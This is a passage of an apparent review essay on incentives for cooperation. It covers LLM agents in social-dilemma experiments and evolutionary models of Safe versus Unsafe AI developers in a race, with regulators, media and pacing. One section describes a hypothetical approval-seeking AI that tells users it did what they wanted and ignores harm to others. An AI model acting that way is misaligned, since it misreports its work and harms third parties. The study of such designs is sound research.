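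Not everyone benefited when average payoffs were high. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. But both averages varied widely between runs.

Reputation did much worse than repetition, and worse still when the models had more information. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet, so a good record didn't earn the reward that the scheme depends on. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under the simpler reputation design also fell as another round became more likely. The average payoff on the same scale was 0.54 with a 70% chance of another round, 0.41 with 80% and 0.32 with 90%. Theory predicts the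 opposite, because a good reputation is worth more when the game is likely to continue.

Reputation worked almost perfectly in the stag hunt, the comparison game. The models averaged 4.9 to 5.0 out of a possible 5 points under the two reputation designs, against 3.7 with no change and 4.3 under contracts. Reputation records were therefore enough when agents only had to coordinate on hunting stag, although the same records failed to sustain cooperation when agents were tempted to defect. Contracts were the least effective change in this game and seemed to confuse GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

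Each combination of models, game and rule ran only three times. This is enough to show that contracts, mediation and repetition raise cooperation a great deal, because the effect appears in all four games. The evidence for ranking contracts above mediation, or one model above another, is much weaker.

### What happens when users switch models

Tewolde and colleagues ran the replicator dynamics described in the first section, in which users switch to models that earn more. In the unmodified games, average payoffs fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the more cooperative models lost users. Average payoffs rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, and reached 1.00 with mediation and contracts. They did not run this calculation for reputation, where partners change every round and one model has no fixed payoff against another.

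This process changed only the models' shares, so no model learned to cooperate. Suppose one model always delegates to the mediator described above, and another delegates half the time and otherwise defects. If they are equally common, the first earns 1.75 on average and the second 1.375, so users switch to the first. Once all users have switched, everyone earns 2, although neither model's behavior has changed.

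The result is still useful because it suggests that competition between models would strengthen these schemes instead of undermining them. But it depends on which models are available. For example, a new model that exploited the others' contracts could also gain users, and the calculation cannot add new models.

### When agents have to punish each other

Contracts take effect automatically once the players accept them, but punishment by other agents works only if one of them chooses to carry it out. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested this kind of punishment on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

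Groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens, and each token contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 tokens. A player who contributed nothing therefore earned 12 more tokens than if it had contributed all 20. In one version, players could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. Five such payments took 15 tokens from a free rider, more than it had gained by not contributing. A player who cared only about its own tokens would never punish in the last round, but people often do.

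The table shows average contributions in the last round for people in earlier experiments and for the six Qwen models, labelled by number of parameters in billions.

| | People | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 3.0 | 9.78 | 12.99 | 11.45 | 15.56 | 12.47 | 8.01 |
| With punishment | 15.2 | 9.53 | 10.79 | 9.12 | 13.59 | 10.29 | 7.50 |
| Change | +12.2 | −0.25 | −2.20 | −2.32 | −1.97 | −2.18 | −0.51 |

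One reason is that the models often punished the wrong players. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players who contributed more received more punishment, which made contributing even less attractive. The punishment a model received in one round had almost no relation to how much it gave in the next, so the models were not taking revenge. The largest model did target low contributors, but contributions still didn't rise.

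Teo also renamed the punishment a deduction, a fee or simply points, without changing its cost. No name consistently raised or lowered contributions, so Teo attributes the decline to the economic cost rather than the harsh word. The data don't fully support this. For the 14-billion-parameter model, last-round contributions ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 depending on the name, a wider gap than the one between playing with and without punishment. For the 7-billion-parameter model, calling it a fee brought contributions to 16.0, slightly above the level without punishment. The experiment produced nothing like the gain seen in humans, but it doesn't show that punishment reliably reduces contributions.

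Teo explains more broadly how these models play by using level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player does not reason about others, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. According to Teo, a language model recognises what kind of game it is in, retrieves a level of reasoning it learned to associate with such games in training, and keeps to that level throughout.

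Several results support this account. Human contributions without punishment fell by 0.91 tokens per round as players learned what others were doing, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described a game without a fixed end. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model almost always contributed its usual amount, even though this could no longer affect later rounds.

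A player like this would be hard to discipline, because punishment works by changing what the target does next. But Teo treats the punishment results as separate from the level-k account, and they may have a simpler explanation, which is that the neutral prompt used for the table did not include the goal of earning as many tokens as possible. People in experiments usually want the money without being told, but a language model may just choose a number that sounds reasonable.

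The punishment study is a working draft by a single author, and it tested one family of small models. The software counted any punishment it couldn't parse as zero, so the models may have punished more than it recorded. Larger models may behave differently, since Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) in which more capable models did defect in the last round.

### Responding to the size of the stakes

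A language-model agent should respond when a designer changes what it can gain by cooperating, but not when only the units change. Two further studies found that agents had problems with both.

Multiplying every payoff in a game by 100, like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars, leaves every comparison between actions the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ignore such changes. They ran 10,000 games in five languages. In each game, one of five commercial models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The payoffs were penalties to minimise, multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

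| Model | Lowest cooperation rate across the ten scales | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The changes differed between models. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as penalties grew. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. Grok and Qwen did this at every penalty scale.

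Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how models process small decimals and how each company trains its models, but the experiment can't separate them. Adding a bonus changes both the incentive and the numbers, so a designer could mistake an effect of the numbers for an effect of the incentive. A test of a bonus therefore also needs a comparison in which only the numbers change.

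*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) changed the incentive itself. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, there is a probability p that a catastrophe destroys everything the players have kept.

If everyone contributes an equal share of 20, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of losing everything. At a 30% risk, that average is 28, so the group does better by contributing nothing. At a 70% risk, it is 12, so the group does better by reaching the target.

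Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Replacing phrases such as "must reach the target" with neutral wording made no difference. Most models contributed less at zero risk when the prompt said that only their own final payoff mattered. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its equal share at high risk.

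Some models could identify the better strategy but didn't act on it. When the researchers asked in separate calls which of the two strategies had the higher average payoff, several models answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game stayed almost the same.

An incentive scheme tested on such agents could therefore appear to work even if it did nothing. A designer who introduced a 90% risk of loss and saw every agent contribute its share might conclude that the risk caused the contributions, even though the same agents would have contributed at a 10% risk. Trials of incentive schemes on language models should include a version with no incentive.

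The prompt also helps explain why these models contributed so readily while those in CoopEval defected. The basic prompt in the collective-risk game never stated the player's goal and twice hinted at an equal split, while CoopEval told models to maximise their own points. Models given a goal can still respond to irrelevant changes. Han and colleagues told theirs to minimise penalties and found that changes in scale still affected them.

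### Responding to what others have done

Repetition and reputation sustain cooperation only if agents respond to each other's past behaviour. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates in the next round by r. A player who defects gains 1 now and loses 2r on average in the next round, if there is one. With an 80% chance of another round, defecting is the better choice unless r is at least 0.625.

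Han and colleagues found that in all five models they tested, the next move depended more on the model's own last move than on its partner's. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. The models still responded somewhat to their partners, but a model that mostly repeats its own last move gives the other player little reason to cooperate.

In the collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five programmed partners. When the partners never contributed, the pool could not reach its target, and when they always contributed 4, it reached the target without the model's contribution. The best response in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model did so. Two models kept contributing even after the outcome was certain.

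Exact equal sharing is also fragile. If five players contribute 20 each and the sixth skips only its last contribution of 2, the pool ends at 118 and the group fails. In mixed groups, this failure often happened because a single model stopped contributing in the last round. Groups that had contributed more than necessary could still succeed.

Population size affects which models spread. Within any one group, the player who contributes least earns the most, so when Huynh and colleagues let a population of only six agents imitate higher earners, selection favoured the smallest contributor and groups succeeded less often. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured a model that contributed its exact share at moderate and high risk. CoopEval's replicator dynamics assume a very large population, so competition among a handful of agents may not produce the same rise in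 cooperation.

Even agents that cooperate as often as people may not respond like people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with language models. More than 600 players in a network played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The researchers tried nine open models, which cooperated at very different rates, and chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation rate was closest to that of the human players.

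On a regular grid, the Llama agents cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%. Both started higher and then levelled off. But cooperation rates varied much less between individual agents than between people, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points instead of 17. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done. The averages agree partly because they come from the best match out of nine. A designer can't rely on such a match to predict how people, or a different model, would react to a new incentive.

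### Prompted agents and trained agents

These experiments left the models' parameters fixed, so they show how models respond to an incentive described in a prompt, not what would happen if a company trained its agents on the resulting payoffs. Training does affect how models start, since instruction tuning raised first-round contributions in Teo's experiments more than any other setting, including model size. But instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests rather than to earn more in a particular game.

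Tewolde and colleagues leave open how their mechanisms would perform with models fine-tuned for the purpose. They cite two 2025 studies, one by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi and one by Piche and colleagues, as examples of fine-tuning models towards moral decisions. They object that this approach depends on users and providers choosing to deploy such models even when a more selfish agent would earn more.

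Learning theory suggests that punishment is the least promising mechanism for agents trained only on their own payoffs. The punisher loses a token immediately and benefits only if others contribute more later, so training could remove punishment before the agents discover that benefit. With mediation, delegating and defecting earn the same as long as the partner never delegates, so two agents who always defect have no regret and no reason to change.

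Contracts don't have this problem once they are in force. Under the contract with a payment of 1.5, cooperating earns 0.5 more than defecting in every round, whatever the partner does. An agent whose regret stays below 1,000 over a million rounds can therefore defect in at most 2,000 of them. But the agents must first accept the contract, and an agent whose partner always rejects it loses nothing by rejecting it too. A designer who can impose the contract could avoid this obstacle.

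## Rewards and penalties for developers in an AI race

Companies that develop AI also respond to incentives and watch their rivals. Researchers have built evolutionary models of an AI race to study when these companies take precautions that slow them down. The developers in these models are hypothetical, and no one has fitted the payoffs to real companies.

### A race between Safe and Unsafe

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model that most of the later work builds on. Two developers race to complete W steps. In each round, a developer that chooses Safe pays a cost c for precautions and advances one step, while one that chooses Unsafe pays nothing and advances s > 1 steps. The two also share a market income of b per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, or they split it if they tie. With probability p, an Unsafe developer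 suffers a disaster and loses everything.

For developers that make the same choice throughout the race, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | (1 − p)(sB/(2W) + b/2) |

The prize counts for more per round when an Unsafe developer wins, because the race then takes only W/s rounds.

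The researchers mostly use W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Two Safe developers then earn 51 each per round, and a Safe developer with an Unsafe rival earns 0.6. If the disaster risk is p, an Unsafe developer earns 152.4(1 − p) against a Safe rival and 77(1 − p) against an Unsafe one, or about 61 and 31 when the risk is 60%. At that risk, each developer earns more by being Unsafe whatever its rival does, but both earn more if both are Safe than if both are Unsafe, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

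The population consists of 100 developers who copy each other by the Fermi rule from the first section. Occasionally one of them tries another strategy at random, but so rarely that the new strategy either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next trial. The researchers calculate how much of the time the whole population is Safe or Unsafe.

### When safety spreads

In a short race with a large prize, b and c have little effect on payoffs. If we ignore them and measure payoffs in units of B/W, two Safe developers earn 1/2 each, and a Safe developer with an Unsafe rival earns nothing. An Unsafe developer earns (1 − p)s against a Safe rival and (1 − p)s/2 against an Unsafe one.

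Developers earn more when all are Safe than when all are Unsafe if 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which gives

p > 1 − 1/s

Safe is risk-dominant, and therefore more likely to take over the population than Unsafe, if 1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), which gives

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%, and they create three regions:

| Disaster risk | Developers earn more if all are | Strategy that spreads |
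|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues argue that only the middle region, which they call the dilemma zone, needs regulation. Its position depends on how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions. The zone runs from 9% to 70% if skipping them makes developers 10% faster, and from 75% to 92% if it makes them four times as fast.

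The population switches abruptly from Unsafe to Safe as the disaster risk rises. With β at 0.01, the payoffs above imply that it is Unsafe about 96% of the time at a risk of 75%, but only 8% of the time at 80%.

A designer faces two problems in the middle region. Up to a risk of about 67%, Unsafe is dominant, so an incentive to be Safe has to be permanent. Between 67% and 78%, the race is a stag hunt, in which Safe is the better reply to a Safe rival, so a temporary incentive could be enough if it moved the population past the tipping point. At a risk of 70%, the tipping point is 81% Safe.

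Even when the risk is above 78%, safety doesn't spread from every starting point. At a risk of 90%, a large population of imitators becomes Safe only if more than 17% of its members start out Safe. In the researchers' population of 100, the Safe share eventually passes that threshold by chance.

### Whose losses count

"Better" refers only to the developers' average payoff and leaves out harm to users and everyone else a disaster might affect. At a risk of 10%, two Unsafe developers together earn 139 per round and two Safe ones earn 102, so Unsafe counts as better. If a disaster also caused outsiders damage worth more than about 2.4 times the prize, Safe would be better overall. At a risk of 30%, damage worth 13% of the prize would be enough.

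The result for low risks also depends on averaging payoffs per round. Two Safe developers each earn 5,100 over a race of 100 rounds, while two Unsafe developers each earn 5,133 over 67 rounds if they avoid disaster. Measured by total payoff, developers do better by all being Unsafe than by all being Safe only if the risk of disaster is below 1%. Averaging per round makes sense if a developer that finishes early can immediately start another race for an equally large prize, but it is doubtful if a company can win the prize only once.

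Han and colleagues also study races so long that the income from each round matters more than the prize. Safety spreads more easily in these races, sometimes even when developers would earn more by being Unsafe. The researchers conclude that a designer should promote risk-taking in those cases. Suppose that monitors detect Unsafe behaviour 30% of the time, that a detected developer loses that round's income, and that the disaster risk is 40%. Developers average 1.09 per round if all are Unsafe and 1 if all are Safe, yet Safe tends to spread. Promoting Unsafe development would raise their average payoff by 9% but bring a 40% chance of disaster, which few regulators would accept if a disaster harmed anyone else.

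### Slowing down Unsafe rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers that can reward and punish each other by changing each other's speed. A punisher is always Safe and slows down a rival that was Unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share its work. Punishing also slows the punisher.

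Suppose first that both lose the same amount of speed, a. If a is less than s, the Unsafe developer still wins, but the race takes r = (W − a)/(s − a) rounds, so the prize is worth less per round. Punishers are risk-dominant over Unsafe developers if

p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

(The preprint prints 2Wr in this formula, but the preceding line of its derivation gives 2W/r.) With W = 100 and s = 1.5, the threshold falls as punishment becomes harsher:

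| Speed each developer loses | Rounds until the Unsafe developer wins | Punishers favoured if disaster risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 132 | 67% |
| 1 | 198 | 60% |
| 1.4 | 986 | 41% |
| 1.5 or more | Never | 33% |

In the last row, punishment stops both developers, so neither wins the prize. Punishers can still spread because they finish races against other punishers. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it lowers the punisher's payoff much less than the target's.

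The thresholds make costly punishment look more effective than it is, because a population of punishers does not last. When everyone is Safe, punishers have no one to punish and earn the same as Safe developers who never punish. Those developers can therefore replace the punishers by chance, and Unsafe developers can then return. At a disaster risk of 70%, if the punisher and the punished developer each lose 1 unit of speed, the formulas imply that the population is still Unsafe about 95% of the time.

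Punishment works much better when it slows the punisher less. If the punisher loses only 0.2 in speed while the Unsafe rival loses 1, their speeds become 0.8 and 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. At the same 70% risk, the population is then Unsafe only about 1% of the time.

But punishment that takes little from the punisher's payoff is just as powerful when the disaster risk is low. At a risk of 10%, a punisher earns 82 against an Unsafe rival, while two Unsafe developers earn 69 each. Punishers therefore spread, and the population is Safe about 93% of the time, although developers earn only 51 each when all are Safe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, meaning that an incentive suppresses fast development that would have raised the developers' average payoff. Whether this is a real loss depends on the harm to outsiders, which the payoffs omit.

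### Helping Safe rivals

A rewarder is also always Safe, and gives up some speed to make a Safe rival faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Suppose that giving help costs 1.5 units of speed and receiving it adds 3. Two rewarders then both move at 2.5, faster than an Unsafe developer, and earn 126 each per round. More generally, rewarders are risk-dominant over Unsafe developers if

p > 1 − (1 + gain − cost)/(3s)

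Here the threshold is 44%. When helping another developer slows the helper by as much as it speeds up the recipient, the threshold stays at 78%, but punishment can lower it even when it slows both sides equally.

Rewarding has its own free-rider problem. If a Safe developer accepts a rewarder's help but gives none in return, it moves at speed 4, wins the whole prize and earns 401, while the rewarder earns 1. Safe developers who give no help therefore replace rewarders, which are rare in all of the researchers' calculations. Rewarders can still reduce Unsafe behaviour by replacing Unsafe developers before they are replaced themselves.

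This instability also keeps rewards from causing over-regulation. When the risk of disaster is low, rewarders may replace Unsafe developers for a time, but Safe developers who give no help soon replace the rewarders. Unsafe developers then return, so the outcome is the same as without rewards. Mutual help at 126 would have been better for developers than all being Unsafe, even with no risk of disaster.

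In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues find punishment at least as effective as reward, except when helping slows the helper a lot but speeds up the recipient much more. With the speed losses in the example above and a disaster risk of 75%, the population chooses Unsafe less often under rewards than under punishment. When both strategies are available, punishers accept the rewarders' help without returning it, and the result is similar to punishment alone. The researchers recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

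A designer outside the race could avoid the free-rider problem by funding the help, for example by giving computing power to developers that take precautions. In the model, however, a Safe developer remains perfectly safe at any speed. If faster work left less time to find faults, these rewards would also increase the risk.

### Commitments with a penalty for breach

In a 2022 model by Han, Lenaerts and others, developers can choose to make a safety commitment, and either their peers or an institution punishes those that break it. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) summarises the model as showing that such agreements can make developers safer without the danger of over-regulation.

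The base model's payoffs suggest why. At a disaster risk of 10%, two developers would earn 69 each if both were Unsafe and 51 each if both were Safe, so neither wants to sign an agreement to be Safe, and without one nobody punishes them. At 60%, they would earn 31 each if both were Unsafe and 51 each if both were Safe, so both want an agreement. A developer that broke it would earn 61, so an expected penalty of more than 10 per round is enough to deter this. The agreement should bind a developer only if its rival signs too, since a Safe developer with an Unsafe rival earns almost nothing.

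Under Becker's condition, the penalty itself must exceed 20 if the institution detects only half of all breaches. Developers have no reason to sign an agreement that protects only outsiders, so Bova and colleagues argue that voluntary commitments cannot replace government targets when disasters harm the public.

### Paying regulators to be vigilant

The sanctions discussed so far come from rival developers or from an institution assumed to enforce the rules reliably. Bova and colleagues instead treat regulators as agents with their own incentives. They build on Clark and Hadfield's 2019 proposal for regulatory markets, in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to check that the companies meet those targets.

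Each private regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods. A high-quality regulator detects 60% of Unsafe developers and slows those it catches to half the speed of a Safe developer. A low-quality regulator detects none but earns 1 more from its business. Developers see which kind of regulator they have before choosing between Safe and Unsafe.

The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty pays only for Unsafe developers that the regulator catches. A vigilant incentive pays every regulator, unless it misses an Unsafe developer. With a government payment of 1.2, a regulator's profits are:

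| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always Unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most in the dilemma zone, where a high-quality regulator can deter developers who would otherwise be Unsafe. Under a bounty, a regulator that deters them has nobody to catch, so it stops investing in quality and the developers become Unsafe again. The auditor in the earlier model faced the same problem. Under the vigilant incentive, the regulator earns 0.2 by investing and nothing otherwise. Any payment above 1, the extra cost of quality, makes investing worthwhile.

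Bova and colleagues simulate 50 regulators and 50 developers who imitate successful members of their own group. With bounties, regulators in the dilemma zone end up with low quality and developers stay Unsafe. With vigilant incentives, many regulators invest and developers are Safe more often, though not always. If developers become Safe regardless of who checks them, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2. Regulators then stop investing, and Unsafe developers can return.

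Larger payments make regulators invest more, but a payment above about 2.8 makes investment worthwhile even when every developer stays Unsafe. Regulators then penalise developers they cannot deter, which the researchers count as over-regulation when the disaster risk is low. A government that regulated directly and always invested would eliminate Unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but would also slow development outside it. Private regulators score better on the researchers' measure because they stop investing where their checks don't change behaviour.

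This advantage depends on ignoring the public's losses. Bova and colleagues suppose that language models carry a disaster risk of around 50% and that skipping precautions makes developers about four times as fast. Most of these cases fall below the dilemma zone, so regulation would mainly count as over-regulation, even though disaster is as likely as not. When the researchers add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of having AI sooner, regulatory markets improve welfare in many more cases. If the harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern.

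The vigilant incentive also requires the government to find out when a regulator has missed something, which it always does in the model. A real government would need its own experts and access to AI systems to do this. If it discovered only half of the missed cases, a low-quality regulator would keep its payment in the other half. The minimum payment would then double from 1 to 2 if developers are Safe only when well supervised.

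### Users who listen to the media

Developers also have a reason to be Safe if users avoid unsafe products. Alalawi and colleagues add users to a model of developers and regulators, and their paper's title describes discerning users as "vital" to effective regulation. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) remove the regulator to see whether media reports alone could be enough to make developers Safe.

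In one example, a user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. A developer gains 0.4 whenever a user adopts its product, and loses 0.2 by being Safe. Users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media identify a developer's behaviour correctly 90% of the time, but following them deducts 0.05 from the user's payoff. Bad media involve no such deduction and are no more accurate than a coin flip.

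Only users who follow good media give developers a reason to be Safe, because other users treat safe and unsafe products alike. A follower of good media adopts 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, which is worth an extra 0.32 to a Safe developer. Developers do better by being Safe only if more than 62.5% of all users follow good media. But once more than 88% of products are safe, good media's reports are no longer worth their cost, and users do better by adopting everything. Developers can then profit by being Unsafe, which makes good media valuable again, and the population keeps cycling.

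The population can also collapse. If fewer than 30% of products are safe, users are better off adopting nothing than paying for good media. Without users, being Safe only costs developers money, so none become Safe and the users stay away. In the researchers' example, which starts with equal shares of all user strategies, the population keeps cycling if 50% of developers are Safe at first, but collapses if only 45% are.

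Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried about 1.17 million starting points with a lower cost of safety and a higher cost of good media, and 38.6% ended in collapse. In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, occasional random choices let populations escape that state. Cooperation still failed if good media were too inaccurate, or if information or safety cost too much.

The model also leaves out the race, since a developer's income depends on how many users adopt its product and being first brings no prize. In a short race for a prize of 10,000, losing some customers would hardly matter. Media pressure is therefore most relevant to companies that depend on current sales. It is also most relevant to harms that fall on users, because users have little reason to avoid a product that works well for them but harms somebody else.

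### Users who choose between two kinds of AI

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) studies that last problem by letting users choose between two AI systems. The first seeks approval, tells users it has done what they wanted, and ignores harm to others. The second checks each request for harm and may change or refuse the request, which makes the system less useful to the person asking. Users talk to each other, remember the harm that past requests caused, and switch systems by the Fermi rule. The model includes a regulator only implicitly.

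Lewis-Sandy proves that, under certain conditions on how readily users notice shared experience, adoption of the self-checking system has a tipping point, above which it almost certainly takes over and below which users drift back to the approval-seeking system. To pass the tipping point, enough users must switch by chance before a limited resource, such as their patience, runs out. This becomes much harder as the number of users who form independent opinions grows, so the theorem sets an upper limit on the size of the community.

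Even a complete takeover by the self-checking system doesn't guarantee safety. The system reduces harm as measured by its own audit, which may underweight something the community values or harm that appears years later. By then, nobody uses the alternative. Lewis-Sandy calls this a trap, but it is permanent partly because of the assumption that users only copy each other. Users could leave if they sometimes tried an alternative on their own or if a new system entered the market.

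The paper is a theoretical preprint by a single author, who used proof-checking software to verify some of the mathematics. It includes no evidence about how real users choose AI systems.

### Few developers, copying and shared disasters

Most of these models have 50 or 100 similar developers that compete in pairs, whereas only a few companies work at the frontier of AI. Han and colleagues also analysed races with more than two teams. When s = 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the upper threshold from 78% to 94% and leaves the lower one at 33%. More teams make it more likely that at least one is Unsafe and wins, so the two-team model understates the problem in larger races.

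Imitation is also a questionable description of large AI companies, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge may be more forward-looking and less likely to copy their peers. But simple retaliation would not help them in a short race. When Han and colleagues include developers that start Safe and then copy their rival's last move, the thresholds don't change. An Unsafe rival gains half a step in the first round, which is enough to win even if both move at the same speed afterwards.

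The imitating developers also know more than real companies would, because they compare average payoffs that already include the risk of disaster. A real company sees only what its rivals have earned so far. Until the first disaster, an Unsafe developer with a Safe rival appears to earn 152 per round regardless of the risk. Companies that copied visible success would therefore become Unsafe even if the true risk were 90%.

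Han and colleagues report that their results for short races hold when a disaster also hits the Safe rival. This is a weak test because that rival has already lost the race, so the disaster takes almost nothing from it. The rival would lose more if a disaster destroyed assets it owned before the race or led governments to shut down the whole industry.

The assumption that the winner takes the whole prize may matter most. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticise existing models for focusing on such races, and point out that open and proprietary AI models can coexist in different parts of the market. Suppose a Safe developer who finishes second to an Unsafe one still gets 20% of the prize when the race ends, and keeps it even if the winner suffers a disaster. With s = 1.5, Safe then becomes risk-dominant at a disaster risk of 59%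 instead of 78%. A designer could therefore shrink the dilemma zone by making second place more valuable, for instance by reserving some public contracts for developers that took precautions. This would not require detecting every Unsafe developer.

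## When rival developers hold back on their own

Companies that look ahead may slow down without any reward or penalty if each expects its rivals to do the same. The developers in the evolutionary race model cannot do this because they only copy strategies that have succeeded. In September 2026, while leaders of several AI companies were calling for slower development, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) showed when two developers that care only about profit would hold back voluntarily.

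### A race against safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each developer chooses how fast to advance its AI's capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. Safety, such as the state of research on keeping AI under control, advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. A disaster can happen only while the more capable developer's AI exceeds the level that safety can handle. It can then happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both developers' profits. If the developers pause after passing that level, the risk remains until safety catches up.

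Each developer's profit grows at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed. The examples below use α = 0.10, β = 0.06, g = 0.5 and a discount rate on future profits of r = 0.10. With these values, profits grow by about 4% per unit of time if both developers race, and by about 2% if both move at the speed of safety.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A developer that follows the racing strategy always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position:

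- A developer that is behind races until it catches up.
- Tied developers race up to the safety threshold and then advance at speed g. If they are already past the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless safety is so far behind that racing on is worth more.
- A developer that is ahead chooses the most profitable moment to let its rival catch up, which may be now, later or never.

### When pacing pays

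Suppose that past the threshold, disasters occur at a constant rate h, called the hazard. Two developers that start tied at the threshold can race forever or pace forever. Per unit of initial profit, these choices are worth:

racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or about a 2% chance of disaster per unit of time. Pacing lowers the developers' profit growth by 2 percentage points and removes the hazard, so it is worthwhile once the hazard is at least that large. If the hazard rises as the developers get further ahead of safety, h is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

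A second cutoff, at (1 − g)α, determines whether racing is an equilibrium. It is 0.05 in the example, which gives three regions:

| Effective hazard | Both follow the racing strategy | Both follow the pacing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 0.05 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

At a hazard of 0.03, each developer's payoff is 12.5 if both pace and 11.1 if both race, so both prefer that they pace. But racing is still an equilibrium. If one of two tied developers slows to the speed of safety while the other races, the racing developer still passes the threshold. Both then face the same risk as before, and the slower developer's payoff falls to 7.1. As in the stag hunt, holding back is worthwhile only if a developer expects its rival to hold back too.

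A leader has more influence because, if it slows down at the threshold, nobody passes the threshold until its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different settings, a developer at the threshold with a small lead gets 0.345 by racing. Slowing down until its rival catches up gets it 0.370 if both then pace, but only 0.340 if both then race.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races forever, so racing forever is no longer its best reply. In the example, halving its speed lowers its profit growth by 0.05, but the leader avoids a larger hazard while its lead lasts.

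Pacing lasts because a rival sees any speed-up at once and races too, so the developer that sped up gains no lead. Developers could also threaten to race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing only when pacing is already worth at least as much as racing. Threats therefore would not help at a hazard of 0.01. In some cases developers can earn more by taking turns developing past the threshold than by pacing, so cooperation between them isn't always safe.

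The developers also have to start close enough to safety. At a hazard of 0.03, tied developers past the threshold pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.6 units of time. If it would take longer, they prefer to keep racing, because they would give up growth by pausing while the risk continues.

### Faster safety research and less secrecy

A designer could make racing less attractive by speeding up safety research. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall from 0.02 and 0.05 to 0.01 and 0.025. At a hazard of 0.03, racing then stops being an equilibrium, while pacing remains one.

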